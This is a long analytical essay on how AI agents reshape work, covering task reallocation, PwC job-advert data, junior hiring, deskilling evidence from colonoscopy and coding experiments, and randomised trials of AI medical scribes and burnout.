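When a machine takes over some tasks, a worker who keeps the same hours has more time for each of the rest and can do it better. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains*, a newsletter from a company that sells assessments of how jobs will change, gives an example. A worker with ten one-hour tasks who loses five has two hours for each of the other five.

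Suppose the handler does each of ten tasks at a quality of 0.8, where 1 is perfect, so output is 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. An agent then takes over five of the tasks and does them equally well. With twice as much time for each of the other five, the handler raises their quality to 0.9. Output rises 80%, to 0.8⁵ × 0.9⁵, or 0.193. A small improvement in any one of the handler's remaining tasks now adds about 60% more output than it would have before, because it multiplies better work on the other tasks. The handler's pay can therefore rise even though the agent does half the tasks.

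However, the handler is still doing the same five tasks. They are worth more and deserve more care, but someone with the same training can do them. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* similarly describes how a lawyer whom AI frees from document review can devote more care to strategy.

If hard work tires the handler so much that two hours produce only the quality that one hour used to, the entire gain from the extra time disappears. If quality drops to 0.75, output falls to 0.078, more than a quarter below where it started. Gans and Goldfarb's summary of their model mentions a fixed amount of time but no loss of quality from fatigue. If the full model also leaves this out, it will tend to overstate the benefit of concentrating a person's whole day on the hardest tasks.

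Some economic models consider how workers feel about tasks. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) deals with employers who do not know which tasks their workers prefer. In *But I Like Doing This!* (Gans, 2026), workers voluntarily put extra, unpaid time into tasks they enjoy. Employers who pay by the hour can't easily stop this, so they have a reason to automate an enjoyable task just to limit the time people spend on it. The model concerns preferences rather than fatigue, but it shows why the remaining tasks need not be the interesting ones.

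The remaining tasks also aren't necessarily the ones people do best. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study jobs as sequences of steps and show that a company may give AI a step that people do better because AI does the steps around it. For example, a handler might be better than the agent at spotting old damage in a photograph. But if the agent does the steps before and after, stopping each claim for a human opinion may cost more than the occasional mistake. Demirer and colleagues also find that, in practice, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones.

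However, people may keep doing some easy tasks. In *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker more productive at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in such a group has little effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay productive at the rest.

### What job adverts show about AI

Employers can keep hiring for the same job while rewriting what it involves, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out. Job adverts can show some of these changes. The largest recent analysis is PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), in which the consultancy examined more than a billion adverts from 27 countries and territories. It uses Autor and Thompson's distinction to divide the jobs most affected by AI into two groups:

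| PwC's name for the group | What AI takes over | Share of adverts | Growth in advertised pay, 2021–2025 | Growth in adverts, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalised | The less expert tasks | 22% | 37% | 39% |
| Democratised | The more expert tasks | 52% | 26% | 17% |

The other 26% of adverts were for jobs with little AI exposure. The shares are global, and PwC repeats them in its edition for Germany without giving German figures.

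If the classification is right, advertised jobs where AI lowers the required expertise outnumber those where it raises it by more than two to one. This is broadly in line with Anthropic's estimate that removing the tasks people bring to Claude would leave work that needs less schooling.

But the classification is uncertain. PwC measured AI exposure by rating how well ten types of AI application can perform 52 human abilities, then weighting the ratings by how much each occupation needs those abilities. Its estimates of expertise come from research by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Dan Carey. Its result seems to reflect what AI could take over, whereas Autor and Thompson compared task lists from two years.

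Some of PwC's examples are also hard to reconcile with other research. PwC lists radiologists among the professionalised jobs, although Anthropic found that Claude did well at their core tasks. PwC also says that bookkeepers and accounting clerks lost their expert tasks to spreadsheets, whereas Autor and Thompson use accounting clerks as their leading example of workers who lost their less expert tasks to automation.

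The growth figures only partly fit the expertise model. Pay rose faster in the professionalised jobs, as the model predicts. PwC's "42% faster" is the difference between 37% and 26% growth, divided by the smaller figure. But job adverts also grew faster in those jobs, whereas Autor and Thompson would expect employment to grow more slowly where fewer people qualify. Rising demand could outweigh that effect. Adverts also measure recruitment rather than employment, so an occupation with high turnover can produce many adverts without growing.

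Childcare managers, whom PwC puts in the democratised group, are one case that fits the model closely. Job adverts for them grew by 111% from 2019, while their pay rose by only 8%. But PwC also points to strong unmet demand for childcare.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of AI. Both growth figures start before ChatGPT appeared, and the two groups contain different occupations, which may have been growing at different rates anyway. In Germany, PwC found almost no relationship between an occupation's AI exposure and how much its required skills had changed since 2019 (a correlation of 0.02), and concluded that other factors probably drove the changes.

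PwC also has a commercial interest in the results. Its press release for the analysis, *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), describes the firm's business as helping clients "reinvent". The report recommends that companies redesign work rather than just automate tasks, and PwC advises on that kind of project.

### Junior and experienced staff

The same AI tool can take the easy part of one person's job and the hard part of another's. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson give the example of writing standard code, which is a minor task for a senior software engineer but the main expert task for a junior one. Senior engineers who no longer have to do it gain time for design. Autor and Thompson predict that senior engineers' pay will rise, that entry-level pay will fall, and that more people may enter the field because doing so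 will require less technical skill.

Employers may instead hire fewer juniors and expect more of them. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, cite research by Westby and colleagues, who found that adverts for junior software jobs declined relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. The junior jobs that remained required more experience, problem-solving and communication. This is fairly direct evidence that requirements rose in an occupation that PwC classifies as needing less expertise because of AI.

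PwC found something similar in the American entry-level jobs most exposed to AI. Between 2019 and 2025, adverts grew by 35% for roles that had acquired many traditionally senior skills, such as people management, and fell by 10% for the others. But PwC counted a skill as new if it appeared more than ten times in an occupation's entry-level adverts in 2025 and no more than five times in 2019. An occupation with more adverts has more chances to pass that threshold, so the counting method may explain some of the link between growth and senior skills.

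In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany ran a survey experiment with managers at 1,435 German companies in manufacturing and the information economy to find out whether they would replace junior employees with AI or only junior tasks. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra staff. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised and clearly structured, while the other half read that it required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. The managers then answered on a five-point scale whether they would use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee.

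Managers who read about the complex work were 0.54 points less willing to use AI. They also rated human oversight of the AI's output as slightly more important, by 0.15 points. This suggests that being junior does not by itself make someone replaceable, and that a trainee who handles disputed claims would be less likely to be replaced than one who handles simple claims. It is also the best evidence here that managers would leave the harder tasks to people.

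This is still evidence about intentions, since the managers were responding to a short description and did not have to hire anyone or pay for the AI. Large companies were also overrepresented, and about two-thirds of the respondents used AI at least several times a week.

Before the experiment, the managers also said they expected AI to reduce their hiring at both levels over the next two years, with a larger reduction for juniors. They did not expect the increased demand for experienced staff to oversee AI that Rost and Stephany had predicted. Experienced people may make up a larger share of new hires even if the number of jobs for them does not grow.

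Researchers disagree about whether AI has already reduced junior employment. Rost and Stephany describe American research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell substantially in the occupations most exposed to AI compared with less exposed ones, with no similar gap among experienced workers. But people can often do the exposed jobs from home, and other research that accounted for this found a weaker link with AI. A study of 110 economies found that job adverts declined in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors.

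If companies do stop hiring juniors, they may later lack experienced people. In Singh's interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink says that new workers become experts by starting with simpler tasks, and that this "pipeline dries up" if AI does those tasks. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows in a model that competition leads companies to automate more early-career tasks than would be best for society. Autor and Thompson are more hopeful, and expect apprenticeships, supervised placements or simulators to replace some of the lost experience if expert workers are valuable enough.

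### Whether harder work brings better pay

Average pay in an occupation can rise because existing workers are paid more or because employers replace less-qualified staff with better-qualified ones. Autor and Thompson found signs of both, but could not confidently separate them. PwC's figures come from job adverts, so they show what companies offer new staff, not what they pay existing staff.

There is even less evidence on whether employers move existing staff to a higher grade. This may depend on how they grade jobs. If the grade is based on the hardest duty in the job description, the handler's grade stays the same, because disputed claims were always part of the job. If it is based on how much of the week is spent on difficult work, the handler could have a good case for promotion.

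Employers also have to notice that the work has changed. A company that only counts calls, as managers at Hana Bank reportedly did, could treat harder work as lower productivity and pay less for it.

Pay does not follow effort either. In lecture slides from March 2026, Autor and Thompson compare American crossing guards, whose median earnings are $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both have to stay alert to prevent collisions, but far fewer people can do the controller's job.

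## Do workers lose the skills that the remaining tasks need?

People who let AI do an unfamiliar task for them often understand it less well afterwards. It is much less certain whether experienced workers lose skills they already have. A Polish study of colonoscopies found a decline, but a larger Norwegian study found none. No study appears to have tested whether lost skill makes the remaining tasks more tiring.

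Workers may lose skills that they build on routine cases and need for difficult ones. A claims handler who reads dozens of simple burst-pipe claims learns what an ordinary plumber's invoice looks like, so an inflated one stands out. If an agent settles the simple claims, the handler still has to spot the inflated invoice but has fewer ordinary ones to compare it with. Bainbridge saw this problem in control rooms. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, describes similar concerns about doctors who lose chances to repeat a task, be corrected and consolidate what they know.

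Writers on AI often use "deskilling" for three different effects:

- An experienced handler gets out of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word only for this effect and considers it the simplest to fix in principle, because the person can start practising again.
- A trainee never learns to read a policy, because the agent has always done it. There is no old skill to revive.
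- A handler who could find the error doesn't look for it, because the agent has already approved the claim. This can happen on the first day with an agent, before anyone has had time to forget anything.

### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the AI was on.

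The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

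The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The mix of patients did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies nearly doubled, to 1,382 including those with AI. The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred. Detection also fell most at centres where it had been highest, which could mean that those centres had had an unusually good few months beforehand.

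On days when doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the rate before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, because doctors found fewer even with the AI's help.

Even if detection really did fall, the doctors may not have lost ability. People with decades of practice would probably not forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI may have left them less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to decide without it. If so, they may have missed adenomas because they looked less carefully.

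In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, some done before the doctors had AI, some while they used it and some after the researchers took it away. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI on | AI off, after doctors had used it |
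|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth fell by 7%, with a confidence interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A decline as large as the adjusted 31% fall in Poland therefore looks unlikely in Norway, although the two studies counted different types of growth. However, AI made no clear difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors' results even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

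The studies also examined different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is more relevant to remaining tasks, because a claims handler works on disputed claims while the agent settles the others.

There is little other evidence on experienced workers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiation treatment said they had become slower without their AI tool, and one doctor makes at least one plan a week by hand to keep in practice. These are self-reports, collected by researchers who expected to find a loss.

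Aviation has a longer record. According to Margondai and colleagues, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If offices follow the same pattern, the handler could still fill in a settlement form but might struggle to work out why the agent had paid the wrong amount, which is the skill the remaining tasks need.

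### Learning to program with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All of them regularly programmed in Python, but none knew Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other group coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used.

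The AI group scored an average of 50% and the other group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though it is often reported as "17% lower". The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that someone checking an agent's code needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

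Scores depended on how people used the AI, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the company's own account of the experiment. Twelve participants had it write or repair their code, and the average scores for these ways of working were below 40%. Another twelve averaged at least 65%:

- Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and fixed their own errors. They were the fastest apart from those who delegated everything.
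- Three asked for code and an explanation of it together.
- Two had the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it.

The researchers didn't assign these methods, so engineers who were keener to learn may have both asked better questions and scored higher. The averages are also very uncertain because the groups had only two or three people each.

Engineer's Codex, a programming newsletter, objects that the experiment measured what people learned from a 35-minute tutorial and didn't test them again a week or a month later. It adds that the quiz left out code writing, the task AI helps with most. The first objection is serious, because people acquire professional skill over months. The second matters less here, because a person who supervises an agent mainly has to read code and find its faults.

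*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edits code itself. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code. Students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time but understood their code much less well (a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations). All the students then had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it before did only slightly better, and they did worse after the researchers accounted for how good each game was to begin with.

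Novices who used the agent understood their code less well than students who knew more about web programming, but their code was as accurate, so a manager who saw only the finished game could not have told the two groups apart.

### When people learned more with AI

Several experiments found that AI helped people learn. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 576 medical trainees in China learned to judge whether growths in lung scans were cancerous. In one, trainees who had AI help with the first 15 scans classified 87.7% of the next 15 correctly without it, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had AI. In another, AI help during a short training workshop raised later accuracy without AI from 67.8% to 71.0%.

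The AI outlined each growth, estimated the chance of cancer and listed features such as size and density. The trainees could see what a prediction was based on and still had to make the diagnosis, which is very different from receiving finished code. He and colleagues cite other experiments in which people did worse after losing access to the AI, mainly when it had given them complete solutions.

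Studies of writing show a similar split. Lira (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI wrote better without it a day later, despite putting less effort into the practice. Showing people an AI-written example worked about as well. In a randomised experiment with students, Reyes found that learning gains from AI lasted at least a week. Students who asked it to explain concepts improved more in their later writing, while those who had it generate text lost their improvement when they no longer had the AI.

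There is also a little evidence from workplaces. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better results among doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI, but they studied only six doctors. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer support staff who had used an AI assistant stayed faster during outages. Perhaps the staff had learned good replies by reading the AI's suggestions.

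So AI can teach when it shows people worked examples and leaves them something to decide. An agent that settles a claim from start to finish does neither unless the handler opens the file and works through it, which takes time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals and found that people tended to get less of the task done when they worked in ways that preserved their understanding. Better software may prevent the loss of skills without improving them. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback led people to hand over less of their thinking to AI, but they did no better afterwards than people who had worked without AI.

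### Not looking, although one could

People may also check less carefully when AI is present, even if they haven't lost any skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advice appeared automatically beside each question. Participants suspended judgement 35% of the time without AI but only 1% with it, although the advice was almost always wrong. Rewarding accuracy made them more careful, so the experimenters concluded that AI had changed participants' "willingness, not capacity".

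Nobody knows whether people would defer as much, or more, when the advice is usually right, as it is in real work. Budzyń and colleagues cite experiments that are at least consistent with people deferring to AI. Doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and people reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

The distinction affects what an employer should do. A handler who has stopped checking the agent's answers might start again tomorrow if the manager allowed time for checks and gave credit for the errors found, but one who never learned to read a policy needs months of training. A handler who stops checking can also lose the ability to check. If the agent is nearly always right, it is sensible to accept each answer, but the handler gets no practice from those claims.

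### Does lost skill make the work more tiring?

Skill loss and exhaustion could make each other worse. A claims handler who is out of practice has to puzzle over a clause they would once have recognised, so each disputed claim takes more effort. By the afternoon, they may be too tired to check the agent's work properly. They would then accept more of it unread, get less practice and find the next disputed claim harder.

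No one seems to have tested either step among people who supervise agents at work. The nearest evidence for the first step comes from experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, which He and colleagues summarise. After losing access to AI, people performed worse on reasoning and comprehension tasks and were less willing to persist. They may have given up because the tasks felt harder or because they had got used to quick answers.

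*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a survey of Chinese university students in which those who depended more on AI also reported more cognitive fatigue and weaker critical thinking. The analysis treated fatigue as a link between dependence and weaker thinking, but the first step of the circle requires the reverse order, with weaker skill causing fatigue. The data are correlational, so they can't show which comes first.

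The second step, from tiredness to poorer checking, has only indirect support. In BCG's "brain fry" study, people with AI-related fatigue reported more mistakes, but each person was surveyed only once, so the fatigue may not have caused the mistakes. In the experiments on short breaks, people felt less tired but didn't clearly perform better, so reducing fatigue doesn't always improve performance.

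The circle could also break, because handling disputed claims is itself practice, at least for the skills they use. Or lost skill could make the job less tiring, because a handler who no longer notices what is wrong with a settlement has nothing to puzzle over. A supervisor who is rested may therefore not be competent. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study knew that they understood their code less well with the agent, but still preferred it because it was quick and easy.

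### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have given up skills to machines before, often without regret. Few accountants can still add a long column of figures as quickly as their predecessors could, but their work no longer requires it. Margondai and colleagues point out that people are often more capable than before when they work with AI, though they may be less capable than before without it. Any such loss may hardly matter if the AI is always available.

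This reply works when the AI is reliable, when its failures are easy to see and when someone else can step in. The insurance office offers examples on both sides:

| Skill | Is the AI reliable? | Would anyone notice a failure? | Could someone else step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up an invoice | Yes, with ordinary software | Yes, the totals disagree | Yes, anyone with a calculator |
| Drafting a standard letter | Usually | Usually, if someone reads it | Yes, most colleagues |
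| Spotting a forged invoice | Hard to know | Often not, because a paid forgery looks like any other claim | Only someone who still practises |

An agent has to be reliable on the specific cases in question, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that. An agent that settles 99% of claims correctly may still be poor at spotting forgeries, which are rare and designed to look normal.

A worker's failures can be as hard to notice as the AI's. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that professionals may not realise how much their skills have declined, and that work done with AI can feel like practice when it isn't. The Polish centres could detect a decline only because they had records of examinations done without the AI, which an insurer lacks if its claims handlers always work with the agent.

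Finding someone to step in is harder if every handler uses the same agent, because they all get out of practice in the same skills and an outage affects all of them at once. Hiring fewer trainees would further reduce the number of people who could step in.

Even a skill that passes all three tests may be worth keeping if a remaining task depends on it. For example, handlers may learn to interpret disputed policies by reading plain ones. If so, handlers who stop reading plain policies will eventually lose the ability to interpret disputed ones, even if the agent reads plain policies reliably, anyone would notice its errors, and colleagues are ready to help.

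## When does AI leave workers less tired, and what can employers change?

AI most clearly leaves workers less tired when it takes over a chore they dislike and gives them results they can check quickly. The best evidence comes from two randomised trials, in which doctors who had software that drafts their notes reported less exhaustion. Employers can find plenty of advice on making supervision less tiring, but hardly anyone has tested it on people who work with agents.

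### How an AI scribe works

Doctors in the United States spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). An AI scribe records the consultation and drafts the note.

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) describe an AI scribe called Abridge in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*. The software transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, picks out the medically relevant facts and arranges them under headings such as the patient's history, the examination and the plan. The doctor then reads, corrects and signs the draft. If a sentence looks odd, the doctor can select it to see the part of the conversation it came from.

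At one hospital network, doctors kept the AI's draft note from only 29% of sessions. In those drafts, they left 80% to 90% of the AI's text unchanged.

A scribe does much less than an agent, because it writes one draft and stops.

### What the trials found

The larger trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working for two months. The smaller trial, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), gave the AI scribe Abridge to 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of Wisconsin. They received it in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group.

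| Scribe | Change in time spent on notes (95% confidence interval) | Change in exhaustion or burnout score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DAX, at UCLA | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −0.32 on a scale of 0 to 4 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Nabla, at UCLA | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) | −0.23 on the same scale (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Abridge, in Wisconsin | −20 minutes per eight-hour day (−26 to −15) | −0.44 on a scale of 1 to 5 (−0.62 to −0.25) |

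Doctors who had DAX reported less exhaustion than the control group, even though DAX did not clearly save time. Time savings are therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit. Part of it could come from doctors expecting the software to help, since all the doctors knew whether they had it.

The UCLA doctors used the scribes in about a third of their visits, and roughly 15% never used them, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The trial's averages include the doctors who never used the scribes, so regular users may have benefited more than those averages suggest.

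In Wisconsin, the share of participants with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. However, Consultant360 reports that their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. The participants had volunteered, so they may have been keener on the software than most of their colleagues.

A third randomised trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), tested two scribes against each other with 160 clinicians at Duke University. Burnout scores fell with both. The trial had no group working without a scribe, so it is better evidence of which product is preferable than of how much scribes help.

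Before-and-after studies report larger drops in burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which covered 263 clinicians in six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, it fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days among the 265 clinicians who answered both surveys. But only about 30% of the 873 users responded at 42 days, according to Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025). If burnout did not change among those who did not respond, the fall for the whole group would be about six percentage points instead of 21.

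The benefit also seems to depend on how much people use the software. Earlier studies cited in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found the clearest effects on time and satisfaction among heavy users. Most of those studies defined heavy users as people who used a scribe for at least 60% or 70% of their notes.

In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) combined three studies and found that the odds of burnout were about half as high with an AI scribe (an odds ratio of 0.47). Their predicted range for the odds ratio in a new setting was 0.06 to 3.82, where a value above 1 means more burnout. They rated the certainty of the burnout evidence as low, partly because most of it concerns two commercial products and unfavourable results may be missing. Their separate estimate for exhaustion isn't only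 about scribes, because it includes a study of software that drafts replies to patients' messages.

Scribes therefore probably make many doctors less exhausted, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Few doctors seem to find them a burden. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who used scribes, 70% said their mental workload during consultations had fallen, 28% reported no change and 2% said it had risen.

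### Why a scribe is easier to supervise than an agent

A doctor who reviews an AI scribe's draft was present at the consultation, so they may notice from memory if the draft puts the pain in the wrong knee. A claims handler who was not there when an agent examined an invoice has to open the file and reconstruct what happened. Checking a note is also fairly quick. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated consultations, documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the consultation. The consultations did not get longer on average, even though doctors had to review the drafts.

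An AI scribe may also take over the harder part of writing notes, contrary to the popular claim that AI leaves workers with the harder tasks. One doctor quoted in OrthoAtlanta's *Note-Taking AI Reduces Doctor Burnout* called editing the drafts "somewhat mindless work" and said that writing a note from scratch hours later "requires more thinking".

Doctors who use an AI scribe still see easy patients, such as someone with a sore throat, between difficult ones. Trials of AI scribes therefore don't test what happens when only difficult cases remain.

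Other medical AI has been less helpful. Gong and colleagues describe a system that warns staff when a child may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With the system, staff rated their workload at 57 out of 100, up from 43. Software that marks possible prostate cancer on scans did not reduce radiologists' workload. These tools make people investigate something they had not noticed themselves, and that work resembles supervising an agent more than correcting a note does.

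Even notes written by AI scribes take some effort to check. The UCLA doctors said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies. None of the 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed used a validated questionnaire to measure the burden of checking.

### Did more patients fill the saved time?

Clinicians used some of the time that AI scribes saved to see more patients, and the amount varied between employers. Rotenstein and colleagues studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health centres, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, those with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on notes than their colleagues. Their total time on patient records fell by only 13 minutes, perhaps because they spent some of the saved time on messages and test results. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

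They also saw about half a patient more per week. For someone with 24 scheduled hours a week and half-hour visits, the extra time with patients would take up about 15 of the 48 minutes saved on notes. None of the five centres made clinicians book extra patients in return for a scribe. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, told Mass General Brigham that such modest savings were unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout seen elsewhere.

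Aslim and colleagues found a much larger change. After doctors became eligible for Abridge, each had five or six more visits a month, and about three more that counted as highly complex. Their billed output rose by 35 units a month, or about 20%. At the paper's values for office visits, six extra visits would account for at most 17 of those units, so much of the increase must have another source, such as more complete billing. Still, these doctors seem to have filled freed time with demanding work, as the invented worker did in the most tiring version of the working day. The paper's results don't include fatigue, so it's unclear whether the extra visits cancelled the relief from writing fewer notes.

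Other employers report increases between these two. The University of California, San Francisco found that billed output rose by 5.8% among doctors who adopted an AI scribe, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. A Florida health system told Becker's Physician Leadership that appointments per day had risen by 6% (*AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*).

Hospitals have a reason to buy AI scribes even if doctors see no more patients. Advisory Board (2026) quotes an observer who says that many health systems now worry less about a direct financial return, because recruiting and retaining doctors costs so much. The Wisconsin health system also cut its spending on remote human scribes by $4.4 million, as the number of clinicians using them fell from 250 to 35. The AI scribes that relieved doctors therefore also took work from some of the people who used to write their notes.

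### Seven proposed changes to work

The evidence for most proposals to help people who supervise agents is much weaker than the evidence for scribes. In the table, "tested" means researchers tried the change and measured the results, "associated" means people who already have it report less strain, and "suggested" means only reasoning or anecdotes support it.

| Change | Evidence that it reduces fatigue | Main cost |
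|---|---|---|
| Limiting the number of agents per person | Suggested | Less output from each worker |
| Batching agents' output | Suggested | Slower answers, idle agents |
| Keeping some routine work | Suggested | Wages for work that software could do |
| Shorter hours at full pay | Tested, but not for fatigue from AI | Higher pay per hour |
| Setting aside time for review | Suggested | Fewer finished tasks |
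| Training and clear workload expectations | Associated | Managers' time, and giving up higher targets |
| Collective agreements | Associated for some of the conditions they protect | Less control for managers |

### Limits, batching and "AI practice"

BCG advises employers to limit the number of agents, but its survey counted AI tools, not agents, so the survey is weak support for any particular limit. The developers who tested Long and colleagues' coordination software thought they could comfortably supervise two or three agents without it, but nobody limited them to that number and measured how tired they were.

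A fixed limit on the number of agents would also fail to account for how much attention each task needs. Four agents that rename files may need less attention than one that rewrites a payment system. Employers may reject a limit because they bought the agents to increase output, and developers who enjoy running many at once may object too. A company could test a limit by restricting half its teams to two agents for a month, then swapping the groups.

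Batching is one part of the "AI practice" that Ranganathan and Ye recommend, meaning agreed habits for when and how people use AI. Ye explained three parts of it to Counts:

- Before a major decision, people pause to hear a counterargument or check that the choice fits the organisation's goals.
- Teams collect AI output that is not urgent and deal with it together, so that people have protected time to concentrate.
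- People set aside time to talk to one another, so that work does not become a solitary exchange with software.

A claims handler could approve an agent's settlements in two batches, at 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., instead of answering a request every few minutes. This should reduce task switching, which developers find tiring, though customers would wait longer and an agent with a question might do nothing for hours. The whole team would also need to work this way, because a handler who batched alone might look slow. At the company Ranganathan and Ye studied, people sped up because they saw colleagues working faster. The proposal is sensible given what they observed, but they have not tested it.

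### Which routine work to keep

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an April 2026 summary from a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists "minimize drudgery" first among six lessons. This is nearly the opposite of leaving workers some easy tasks, which employers might do if easy work gives people a rest. Over three years, the group's researchers held interviews and workshops with more than 50 companies that were trying out generative AI. Armstrong and Shah acknowledge that some workers enjoy their routine tasks, and report that companies risk resistance when they use AI for work people like. They advise starting with bottlenecks that both workers and employers would be glad to lose.

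The scribe trials support this advice, since many doctors dislike writing notes. Employers can also combine the two proposals by letting workers choose which tasks to give up. One handler might give up matching invoices, while another keeps it as a rest. But an employer has an obvious reason to refuse the second handler, because the agent does that work more cheaply. The handler would have a weak case without measurements showing that keeping the task improves health or accuracy.

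The group's other lessons are to promote learning, preserve teamwork, design interfaces well, maintain subject expertise, and hold workers accountable for what they produce with AI. The group says interfaces should help people understand what is happening and why, without overloading them. Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers keep workers accountable by planting random errors and rewarding people who catch them.

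Planted errors might make checking less monotonous, because people would find errors more often, but also more stressful, because any mistake could be a test. The summary gives no measurements of fatigue, so its lessons are informed suggestions.

### Shorter hours and time to review

A shorter week is the only change in the table that has been tested in a large trial, but that trial did not examine AI. Convictional's four-day week provides only anecdotal evidence from one small firm. Paying the same wages for four-fifths of the hours raises the cost of each hour by 25%. An employer may recover that cost if people do as much in four days as they did in five, but an insurer that has to answer the phone all week may need to hire more staff.

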